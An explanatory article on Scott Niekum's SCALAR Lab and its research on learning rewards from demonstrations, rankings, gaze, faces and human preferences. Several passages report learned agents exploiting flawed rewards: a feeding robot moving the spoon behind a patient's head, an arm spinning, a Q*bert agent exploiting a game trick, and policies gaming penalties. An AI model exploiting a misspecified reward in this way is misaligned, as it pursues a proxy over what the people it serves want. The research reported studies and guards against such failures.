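# Scott Niekum's SCALAR Lab: Reward Learning and Safe Robot Learning

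## The lab, its people and the problem of telling a robot what to do

Scott Niekum is a professor of computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he directs the SCALAR Lab. The group studies how robots and other AI systems can infer what people want them to do, and how to bound the chance that the resulting behavior is unsafe. Niekum started it at the University of Texas at Austin in 2015 as the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab, or PeARL, with household and workplace robots in mind, and moved to Amherst in 2022. Much of the group's recent work concerns language models.

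On an earlier version of his UMass Amherst homepage, Niekum mentions a robot that clears a dinner table, keeps getting better at it and, with high probability, avoids spills and collisions. At every moment, this robot is in some state (the positions of the plates, the glasses and its own arm) and has to choose an action. A *policy* is a rule that gives its action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. A *reward function* scores each step, for example plus one when a plate reaches the dishwasher and minus five when a glass tips over. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode, here one cleared table, and a *partial return* is the sum over a short segment. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. This target is usually written E[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at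 step t and the discount factor γ, a number below one, gives later rewards less weight.

An algorithm can learn a reward function from people, so nobody has to write it out. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward function from demonstrated behaviour. For example, a person clears the table a few times, and an algorithm works out which scores would make that behaviour sensible. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people pick the better of two outputs, such as two short clips of the robot at work. An algorithm fits a reward function to their choices and then trains a policy to score well on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) established this approach and tested it on Atari games and simulated robot locomotion. Feedback from non-experts on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough to train it without access to the true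 reward. Developers of language models later made RLHF a standard part of training.

### Why rewards are hard to write

It is harder than it looks to write a reward function for clearing a dinner table. A robot that earns a point for every plate it puts in the dishwasher has no reason to scrape the plates first, or to leave a plate that someone is still eating from. Each omission calls for another term in the reward, and the designer has to weight the terms against each other, for example by deciding how many loaded plates make up for one broken glass. Niekum used tennis as his example in an interview for his department at Austin (Hodges, 2017, *New Faculty Profile*). He argued that even experts struggle to define a good swing in code, while anyone decent at the game can demonstrate one.

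Designers also face a trade-off between rewards that are easy to specify and rewards that are easy to learn from. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) starts from this problem. A designer can easily specify a sparse reward, such as one point when the table is clear and nothing before that. But a robot that begins by moving at random may go a very long time without clearing a table, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. A dense reward, which gives credit for progress along the way, speeds up learning but is much harder to specify.

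In practice, designers adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) that this trial and error assures good behaviour only in the training environment. A reward tuned in a kitchen full of sturdy mugs may not teach a robot to be careful with wine glasses. Niekum later co-wrote *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), according to his UMass Amherst publication list.

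Demonstrations remove the need to write a reward function by hand, but many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, as Cui and Niekum note in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. If a person always carries the glasses out before the plates, the robot cannot tell from this alone whether the order matters or the glasses were just closer. In much of its early work, the lab tried to settle such questions with evidence that people can give with little effort.

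### From Amherst to Austin and back

According to Niekum's curriculum vitae, he earned his doctorate at UMass Amherst in 2013 under Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, with a thesis on learning from unstructured demonstrations. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow with Christopher Atkeson at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. He joined UT Austin as an assistant professor in August 2015 and was an associate professor when he returned to UMass Amherst in September 2022.

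The PeARL group listed three questions on its web page: how human demonstrations can give a robot a start, how a robot can improve its understanding of the world by acting in it, and how it can learn from noisy interactions and still offer strong probabilistic guarantees. Niekum kept these questions almost word for word when he moved to Amherst, but he changed "robots" to "agents" in several places and added a question about whether inferred objectives match human desires. On his current UMass Amherst homepage, he gives his goal as alignment with human objectives, in settings from large language models to robotics.

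The lab's new name, SCALAR, has two expansions. On the homepage, Niekum expands it as "Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics". In their papers, lab members write "Safe, Correct, and Aligned Learning and Robotics Lab", and still did in July 2026, in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. The old name, PeARL, remains on UMass Amherst's *Scott Niekum* directory page.

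Public and military research agencies funded most of the lab's work in Austin. The acknowledgements of *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) list the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Army Research Office. The largest single award on Niekum's curriculum vitae, about $1.6 million from Army Futures Command, was for collaborative search by people and AI systems. An NSF CAREER award of about $525,000 supported safe and efficient robot learning from demonstration. Since the move, the lab has received money from the NSF and from three organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI: the Center for AI Safety, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy. The first two appear in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Niekum is also an Amazon Scholar at Amazon Robotics.

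### Words, critiques, glances and faces

A demonstration shows what a person did but leaves out most of the reasons. In *Professor Scott Niekum Teaches Robots to Help Humans with Dreaded Tasks* (Hodges, 2018), Niekum said that gaze and language reveal a lot about people's goals and intentions, but gaze is hard to track from video and language is notoriously hard to interpret. His students therefore looked for ways to use such signals without assuming they knew exactly what the signals meant.

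Prasoon Goyal worked on using language to guide reinforcement learning. He and his co-authors tested their method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a character crosses rooms full of ladders, ropes and skulls. A player acting at random almost never reaches a goal. They paid online workers to describe three-second clips of human play as instructions, and kept 6,870 descriptions. They then trained a neural network called LEARN to judge whether a sentence matched a tally of the actions in a stretch of play. During reinforcement learning, LEARN compares the agent's actions so far with an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". It outputs a potential φ, the probability that the two are related minus the probability that they are not. At each step the agent receives a bonus of γφ(now) − φ(one step earlier), where γ is the discount factor. Because each bonus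 is a difference between successive potentials, the potentials mostly cancel over an episode. Goyal and colleagues prove that a policy that was optimal without the bonus is still optimal with it, although a poor instruction can slow learning.

Over 15 tasks and 500,000 steps of training, agents with the language bonus completed 1,529 successful episodes on average, against 903 without it. The paper calls this a 60% improvement, but the figures give 69%. The bonus sped up learning significantly in 11 tasks and slowed it in one. Language also lets people with no technical training specify what matters in a task. The word "jump" caused trouble because people use it for jumping straight up, to the left and to the right, which are separate actions in the game. LEARN also received only the tally of actions and no picture of the room, so it could not connect advice like "avoid the skulls" to anything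 in the room.

In Yuchen Cui and Niekum's 2018 method, Active Reward learning from Critiques (ARC), the robot proposes a course of action and a person marks which stretches are good and which are bad. The method builds on Bayesian IRL, which keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Under a candidate reward R, the probability that action a is a good one in state s is exp(αQ(s,a,R))/Z, where Q is the expected return after taking that action, α represents how reliable the person's judgement is, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. For each action in a stretch marked bad, ARC uses one minus that probability. To choose what to show next, the robot samples reward functions from its current distribution, computes what an agent would do under each, and picks the behaviour whose critique should shift the distribution most.

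Cui and Niekum illustrate the selection rule on a five-by-five grid, where each question is about a single action. After two initial demonstrations, four questions reduced policy loss, a measure of how far the learned behaviour falls short, from 60% to zero. This is a toy problem, but they also report that ARC compared favourably with earlier methods in larger simulations. Critiques give direct evidence about what *not* to do, which a good demonstration cannot. The person giving them doesn't need to know how to operate the robot and could answer from a remote call centre. However, a bad mark rules something out without showing the right alternative, and because the method applies the mark to every action in the stretch, it also counts harmless movements around a mistake as mistakes.

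Both of these signals take deliberate effort, whereas people produce gaze data simply by looking at the screen as they demonstrate. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020), Akanksha Saran, Ruohan Zhang, Short and Niekum first checked whether people and successful game-playing agents attend to the same parts of the screen. Across six Atari games, a trained agent's attention matched human gaze for its own game better than for any of the other five. They then added a penalty to the training of imitation learners, which copy a demonstrator or infer a reward from one. If g is the share of human gaze that falls on a patch of the screen and f is the share of the network's activation there, the penalty is the sum over all patches of g·log(g/f). It is large when the network has little activation where the person looked, for instance at the small ball in *Breakout*,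 and patches where nobody looked add nothing to it.

Across 20 games, the penalty improved plain copying of actions by 95% on average, copying from video without recorded actions by 343%, and T-REX, the lab's method for learning a reward from ranked demonstrations, by 390%. These averages need some caution, since a few games with a baseline near zero can raise them a lot. The method is practical because the learner needs gaze data only in training. A glance marks a spot as important, but the absence of one is little evidence that a spot is unimportant, because people also attend to things they are not looking at, as Saran and Short stress. The penalty therefore ignores the unwatched patches.

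Learning from facial reactions requires no demonstrations. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method in which people only watch an agent at work. Seventeen participants saw a simulated taxi earn 6 points for picking up a passenger, lose 1 for hitting a roadblock and lose 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score, which gave them a reason to care. The researchers told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research, and did not ask them to teach. A neural network then learned to predict the reward from facial movements and head motion around each event.

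The researchers then tested the network live on ten new observers. The taxi started with no information about which objects were good or bad, and updated its estimates from the observer's face as it drove. In nine of the ten sessions it did better than a taxi choosing at random, which is a low bar. More surprisingly, the same network, slightly adapted, could rank eight recordings of a robot arm sorting cans for recycling. Its ranking agreed with the true one at a Kendall's τ of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, so something in the faces carried over between tasks. Single expressions are much harder to interpret, because a smile can signal satisfaction, amusement or frustration, and reactions arrive late or even ahead of the event. When the study's six authors tried reading the faces themselves, only one did significantly better than chance. The participants also sat in a quiet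 room with nothing else to watch, whereas people at home may not even be in the same room as the robot.

### Where the students went

These projects grew into doctoral theses. Seven students had finished under Niekum by early 2024, all of them at UT Austin.

| Graduate | Finished | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Brown | 2020 | *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* |
| Ajinkya Jain | 2021 | *Learning and Leveraging Kinematics for Robot Motion Planning Under Uncertainty* |
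| Yuchen Cui | 2021 | *Efficient Algorithms for Low-Effort Human Teaching of Robots* |
| Akanksha Saran | 2021 | *Leveraging Multimodal Human Cues to Enhance Robot Learning from Demonstration* |
| Prasoon Goyal | 2022 | *Using Natural Language to Aid Task Specification in Sequential Decision Making Problems* |
| Wonjoon Goo | 2022 | *Imitation Learning with Auxiliary, Suboptimal, and Task-Agnostic Data* |
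| Mincheol Kim | 2022 | *Reliable, Robust, and Adaptable Dexterous Manipulation via Mechanical and Computational Optimization* |

Brown has built a research group similar to the one he came from, the Aligned, Robust, and Interactive Autonomy (ARIA) Lab at the University of Utah. It works on reward learning, safety and robustness, and assistive and medical robots. His goals in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) include performance bounds for rewards learned from any type of human feedback and "unit tests" for alignment. Saran kept publishing with Niekum after her doctorate, and in 2022 they studied another signal, the sound of people's voices as they teach a robot. In the same year, Cui and Niekum examined whether large pretrained models could take over specifying a robot's task.

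Harshit Sikchi and Caleb Chuck were still doctoral students in early 2024, and both co-authored lab papers in 2025. Josiah Hanna was Peter Stone's student at UT Austin and an affiliate of PeARL. He wrote several papers with Niekum on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform using data gathered by a different one.

### Safety at design time, and the turn to language models

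In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Scott Niekum* page, Niekum writes that after-the-fact fixes will probably not deal with every alignment problem, safety concern or social harm, and that many of these are best addressed while a system is being designed. His two examples are learning methods that take risk into account and models built so that outsiders can audit them. He argues that by the time many harms appear, it will be too late to change the underlying technology or the habits of the people who build it. In 2018 he made a more optimistic version of the point to Hodges, comparing safety guarantees for robots with the tools engineers use to make sure bridges stand. He does not reject later fixes altogether, and the lab's July 2026 paper is about aligning a language model at inference time, when it is already in use.

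His teaching and speaking also moved from robots to AI in general. In 2017 he told Hodges that he hoped to see a pilot programme of teachable robots in Austin homes within five years. Until early 2021 he regularly spoke on scaling probabilistically safe learning to robotics, and in February 2023 he spoke at OpenAI in San Francisco about models of human preference. His graduate course CS 690S was called "Human-Centric Machine Learning" in spring 2024. By spring 2026 it was called "AI Alignment" and included sessions on deception, red teaming and the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers (Niekum, 2026, *CS 690S*). He also co-founded the Reinforcement Learning Conference, which first met in August 2024. His lab published four papers there the following year.

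The lab now also works on language-model agents. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, a project Amazon supported with a gift, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) have an agent run experiments in an unfamiliar environment. A second model condenses the successes and failures into short written lessons for later attempts, and neither model's weights change. On the two hardest levels of a set of physics puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved nothing unaided. It solved 11% and 20% when it could experiment but not keep what it learned, and 82.7% and 96% of new instances with the stored lessons. GPT-6 Astra went from 6% and 0% to 100% and 76%. Useful new lessons eventually ran out, however.

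## Learning from demonstrations: how a robot can do better than its teacher

Gaze, words and facial reactions can help a robot interpret a demonstration, but they don't improve the demonstration itself. Someone who knows how to clear a table may still be clumsy when steering a robot arm. From 2019, Niekum's lab developed methods that let a robot learn from such a person's demonstrations and then do the task better than they did.

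Whether a robot can do better than its teacher depends on what it takes from the demonstration. *Behavioural cloning* copies actions by training a policy to predict, from each recorded state, the action the person took there. If the person carries one plate at a time, so will the robot. A cloned policy usually does about as well as the demonstrator does on average. It can do worse, because a small error may lead to states the person never visited, where the robot has no example to copy.

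Other methods match the demonstrator's behaviour as a whole, so the demonstrator's performance is still the target. For example, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a network to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and trains the robot's policy until the network no longer can.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the goal behind the demonstrator's behaviour, so that the robot might find a better way to reach it, such as stacking the plates. But most IRL methods before 2019 searched for a reward function that made the demonstrations look nearly optimal, which built the demonstrator's flaws into the goal. To avoid copying those flaws, the robot needs some evidence of what better and worse attempts look like.

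### T-REX: learning from a ranking

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which gets this evidence from a ranking. Someone sorts a handful of demonstrations, all of which may be poor, from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a score, and the scores in a demonstration add up to its predicted return. Training adjusts the network until better demonstrations have higher predicted returns. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned scores, with no further help from people. Because the network takes only states as input, T-REX can learn from video without a record of the demonstrator's actions.

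The network learns from pairs. If the worse demonstration has predicted return J₁ and the better one J₂, the probability that the second is better is

P = exp(J₂) / (exp(J₁) + exp(J₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(J₂ − J₁)))

and the loss is −ln P. With predicted returns of 3 and 5, P is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With the two returns the wrong way round, P falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13, so training corrects these pairs most strongly. A reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any single demonstration, gives P = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 for every pair, so it cannot explain a ranking. The formula assumes that people compare behaviour by its summed reward, which Niekum and others later disputed.

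Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a neural network on images. T-REX cuts the demonstrations into thousands of short clips and gives each clip the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, since a bad player also has good moments. For most of the Atari games, the researchers also chose pairs in which the clip from the better game started no earlier than the clip from the worse one. This encourages scores that rise as the player makes progress.

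Most of the demonstrators were partly trained reinforcement learning agents, and the researchers ranked their attempts by true score. From 12 attempts per game, with the score hidden from the network, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four. The researchers also tested T-REX on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the goal was to move forward as fast as possible. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the best of the nine poorest demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5. T-REX covered 46.9, still far below the 199 reached by an agent trained on the true reward.

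T-REX scored 0 in *Hero*, a maze game with several objectives, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. With recordings of novice human players, it beat the best of them in three of five games but not in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Ms Pacman*, which also involve mazes and competing objectives. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it covered a distance of 7.3, against 54.6 for the best demonstration in the stronger set. Even a high score is weak evidence that T-REX has inferred the goal. In *Q\*bert* the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, yet the agent scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800 because it had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge.

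The ranking doesn't have to be fully accurate. When online workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, their majority votes were right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It also worked on most of the robot tasks when the researchers ranked a learning agent's attempts from earliest to latest.

### D-REX: a ranking without a person

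Ranking demonstrations is tedious, and old recordings often have no rankings. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes this step with Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX). D-REX clones the demonstrator, runs the clone many times with a growing share of its actions replaced by random ones, and ranks the runs by the amount of noise. The Atari experiments used five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions, with 20 runs at each. T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking. Whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases is probably something the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

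D-REX assumes that the clone is clearly better than random play and that more noise makes it worse. The second assumption can fail in *Breakout*, where the player has to release a new ball after losing one. A noise-free clone may never do so, while random actions release the ball sooner or later. A little noise then improves play, but D-REX ranks the noisier runs below the noise-free ones. The researchers therefore kept some noise in even the runs ranked highest. They also added recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last, because otherwise the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting a small reward for being alive. This fix relies on human knowledge, which the method was meant to do without. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises the more general objection that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains.

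D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks: both MuJoCo robots and every Atari game except *Pong*. The table gives the Atari scores for both methods, which started from different demonstrations. Each score is the average for the best of three training runs. The last column shows an agent whose only reward was one point for every time step it survived.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX | Survival bonus only |
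|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

Brown and colleagues included the survival bonus to check that D-REX had learned more than how to stay alive, and D-REX did better than the bonus on every task except *Pong*. But an agent trained on the bonus alone also beat the best demonstration in *Beam Rider*, *Breakout* and *Q\*bert*. The results in *Enduro* and *Seaquest* are better evidence that D-REX inferred a goal, because an agent can survive indefinitely in those games without playing.

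The same paper gives a condition under which a robot is certain to outperform its teacher. It applies when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one:

(optimal return − demonstrator's return) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

Here ε_Φ measures how far the features the robot encounters differ from those an optimal policy would encounter, and ‖ε‖ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the learned reward is never off by more than 0.01, the last term is 2. The teacher must then fall short of optimal by more than 2, even if ε_Φ is zero, so a nearly perfect teacher leaves too little room for improvement to meet the condition. The condition is also hard to check, because the largest error may be in a state that no demonstration reached.

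### When the learned reward is wrong

Daniel Brown later helped show how large these errors can be. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied rewards that fit people's comparisons for the wrong reasons. They generated data much as D-REX does, by adding noise to a policy, but they started from an expert and labelled each pair using the true reward. A network trained on 52,326 comparisons learned a reward that predicted new comparisons almost perfectly, but policies trained on that reward did badly in three simulated tasks.

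| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded run brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because speed and reward happened to be slightly correlated in the data. Both policies scored higher than the expert under the learned rewards, so the fault was in the rewards rather than the reinforcement learning.

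This is the opposite of extrapolation, since the training data included the expert's own runs and the new policies did far worse. However, it does not overturn the T-REX results. On HalfCheetah, with enough comparisons, the learned reward correctly rated the expert above the policy trained on that reward. Tien and colleagues point out that this agrees with T-REX, and attribute it to the task being simple, with a reward that depends almost entirely on forward speed. T-REX's failures in maze games with several objectives fit the same explanation. Extrapolation seems to work when doing more of what the demonstrator did improves the result, and to be unreliable when the goal combines several conditions.

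The obvious remedies did not help much. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate at feeding from 6% to 60% but left scratching at about 1%. A penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. Performance also stayed poor after fifty rounds of new comparisons on the policy's latest behaviour. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, did help, as did adding an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. But both changes require someone to know which features matter, which reward learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

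A correct reward is not always enough either. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

### The ranking game: demonstrations and rankings together

T-REX and D-REX learn a reward once and then leave it alone, so nothing corrects the reward when the policy reaches unfamiliar states. In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) keep updating it. They describe imitation as a game between two players. The policy player looks for the behaviour with the highest return under the current reward R. The reward player looks for an R that agrees with a set of rankings, by minimising

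L_k = E_worse[(R − 0)²] + E_better[(R − k)²]

The first average is over states in the lower-ranked behaviour and the second is over states in the higher-ranked one. The loss pulls the reward towards 0 in the first group and towards a chosen value k in the second. In every round, the expert's demonstration ranks above the policy's latest behaviour. If the policy starts spinning its arm to exploit an error in the reward, the next update lowers the reward for spinning. The same loss can also use rankings of other, imperfect attempts. T-REX is the special case with a fixed set of ranked attempts and the pairwise loss described above. Methods such as GAIL are the special case in which the only ranking is "expert above robot".

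Combining the two kinds of data helped in two simulated tasks, opening a door with a gripper and turning a pen in a robotic hand. Earlier methods failed at both when they were given the expert's states but not its actions, even with more expert data. The ranking game came close to the expert's performance once the researchers added ten ranked attempts. T-REX did not, although its rankings included the expert. On a simulated humanoid, the ranking game reached 97% of the expert's score from a single demonstration without actions, compared with 78% for the best earlier method.

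Sikchi and colleagues prove that when both players are close to their best responses, the robot's return is close to the expert's, so the robot should not do much worse or much better than the expert. The method is therefore a way to match a good teacher reliably, and is no longer meant to surpass a poor one. The researchers also found that the learned rewards were not robust enough to reuse, and they warn against high-stakes use without further safety checks.

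### Dual RL: learning from how often states occur

The lab's next step was to describe imitation and reinforcement learning in the same terms. A policy π determines how often the robot will be in each state and take each action there. Its visitation distribution d^π(s,a) records these frequencies, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is, up to a constant factor, the average reward under d^π, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a distribution. Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual RL*, start from the objective

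maximise E_{d^π}[r(s,a)] − α·D_f(d^π ‖ d^O)

where d^O is the distribution in some recorded data, D_f measures how far apart the two distributions are, and α sets how strongly to penalise the difference. The penalty matters in *offline* learning, where the robot has only a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out an action to see whether its estimate was right.

A robot can only be in a state as often as its actions lead there, so the frequencies must satisfy a constraint at every state. Lagrangian duality, a standard technique, replaces these constraints with a value for each state, or for each state and action. An algorithm can solve the resulting unconstrained problem using only recorded data. If the reward is zero and d^O comes from an expert, only the penalty for differing from the expert remains, which is imitation learning. With a real reward and ordinary recordings, the same formula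 gives offline reinforcement learning. More than a dozen published algorithms, many with different derivations, are versions of this formula.

This common form exposed a weakness in earlier imitation methods that add mixed-quality recordings to a few expert ones. They estimate how much more often the expert visits each state than the recordings do, which requires the recordings to cover everything the expert does. The paper's alternative, ReCOIL, blends the same share of the mixed recordings into both sides and matches the blends:

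β·d^π + (1 − β)·d^S with β·d^E + (1 − β)·d^S

Here d^S comes from the mixed recordings, d^E from the expert, and β is a fixed share between zero and one. The blends are equal only if d^π equals d^E, so matching them still means matching the expert, but the algorithm no longer has to estimate the ratio. In one simulated hammering task, ReCOIL scored 95.8, against 5.5 for the next best method and 125.7 for the expert. Its advantage depends on the data, and when the recordings combined human and expert attempts, it scored 125.2, against 122.6 for plain behavioural cloning trained on all the recordings.

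### From a sentence to a policy

All these methods need a new round of training for each task. A *behavioural foundation model* does most of this work in advance. It trains on recordings of a robot moving about, without any rewards, and learns a set of features φ(s) that describe each state, along with a whole family of policies. Each policy has a code z and is nearly optimal for the reward φ(s)·z, a weighted sum of the features. For a new reward r, the model finds the right code by linear regression:

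z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ·r]

This takes one calculation and no further training, but the features must be able to express the reward. If they leave out something that matters, the regression returns the closest reward they can express, and the robot optimises that.

*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) uses such a model to turn a sentence into behaviour. A video model first generates a clip of what the instruction might look like. The clip may show movements the robot can't make, so the system replaces each frame with the most similar one from the robot's own recordings. It then scores states by how much more common they are in this new sequence than in the recordings as a whole, and the regression gives a policy that imitates the sequence. The prompts for a simulated two-legged walker included "do lunges" and "crawl like a worm", which would be hard to write rewards for.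 The system can also start from a video of a different body, such as a YouTube clip.

Earlier systems trained a policy on a vision-language model's scores of the agent's behaviour. Sikchi and colleagues chose imitation partly because policies can exploit such scores, whereas only one pattern of behaviour matches the imagined one. As in the ranking game, this protection limits performance, because the generated video is now the teacher and RLZero cannot detect when it shows the task done badly.

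Later papers are about the foundation models themselves. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, which Niekum co-wrote with Sikchi and others in 2025, is about adjusting them quickly to a task. ML Anthology lists a 2026 ICLR paper by Pranaya Jajoo, Sikchi, Niekum and others on a simpler way to train them, by predicting how a compressed description of the state will change. Its title calls this approach "a strong baseline".

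## What a human preference reveals about a reward

T-REX and most RLHF systems use a *preference model*, a formula that links the reward to the probability that a person prefers one segment of behaviour to another. Their model assumes that people compare segments by summed reward. W. Bradley Knox of UT Austin, Niekum and their co-authors argue that people judge behaviour differently, and that the difference affects what an algorithm learns.

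### Partial return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two preference models. In the usual one, which they call the partial-return model, the probability that a person prefers segment σ₁ to segment σ₂ is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂))

Here Σr(σ) is the partial return of a segment and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the same curve T-REX uses for ranked pairs. Their alternative uses *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour from the same starting state:

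P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

When actions have predictable results, regret(σ) = V\*(start) − [Σr(σ) + V\*(end)], where V\*(s) is the highest return the agent can still achieve from state s.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. The steps towards the goal are optimal and have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that a person will prefer the first segment with probability logistic(4), or 98%.

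The models can also favour opposite segments. A car speeding towards a brick wall has not yet lost any reward, but a car that escapes a crash with a scrape has lost some, so the partial-return model favours the car that is about to crash.

When chance affects the results, regret depends on the quality of each decision rather than its outcome. The *optimal advantage* A\*(s,a) is how much an action changes the best achievable return from a state. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other, and regret is the negative of the sum of these advantages. Buying a lottery ticket at bad odds therefore has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins.

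### What comparisons can identify

A preference model is *identifiable* if unlimited comparisons generated by it are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward. Knox and his co-authors prove that the regret model has this property. Only optimal segments have zero regret, so they always rank highest, and together they identify the optimal actions in every state.

The partial-return model can fail in three situations. One is when people answer without noise. Suppose they can choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, people who compare partial returns rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so their answers don't show whether to gamble.

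Tasks that can end early cause another problem. Adding two points to every step in the robot example changes the reward per step from −1 to +1. This doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length, but the robot now earns the most reward by never reaching the goal. Finally, comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor. Developers of language models typically use such comparisons, treating a whole response as one step.

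These proofs assume ideal data and do not show which model people follow. To find out, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to direct a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers kept 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

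The regret model predicted these preferences better, with a loss of 0.57 on held-out data, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing 50/50. The regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57% and the partial-return model about 54%, so both left much of the choice unexplained. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

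The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model, while with about 180 or more, both models did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those comparisons, it did worse than acting at random.

The study covers one small game, and its participants had learned the reward function beforehand, unlike labellers in ordinary RLHF. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. The researchers deliberately made this difficult in the delivery task, so the model's better fit there is evidence for it.

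### What people believe the agent can do

The regret model values the end of a segment as if the agent will act perfectly from then on. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues question this assumption in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). They describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a labeller who prefers it may lead an imperfect car to drive off the edge. Their model replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the labeller *believes* the agent will follow.

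They also bound the loss in return caused by a wrong belief. If the labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy's expected return is at most δ/(1 − γ) below that of the best policy that any labelling of the same pairs could produce. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and an error δ of 1, the loss is at most 10. The proof assumes noise-free comparisons of single steps and a policy that can set its action in each state separately, so it does not cover neural networks.

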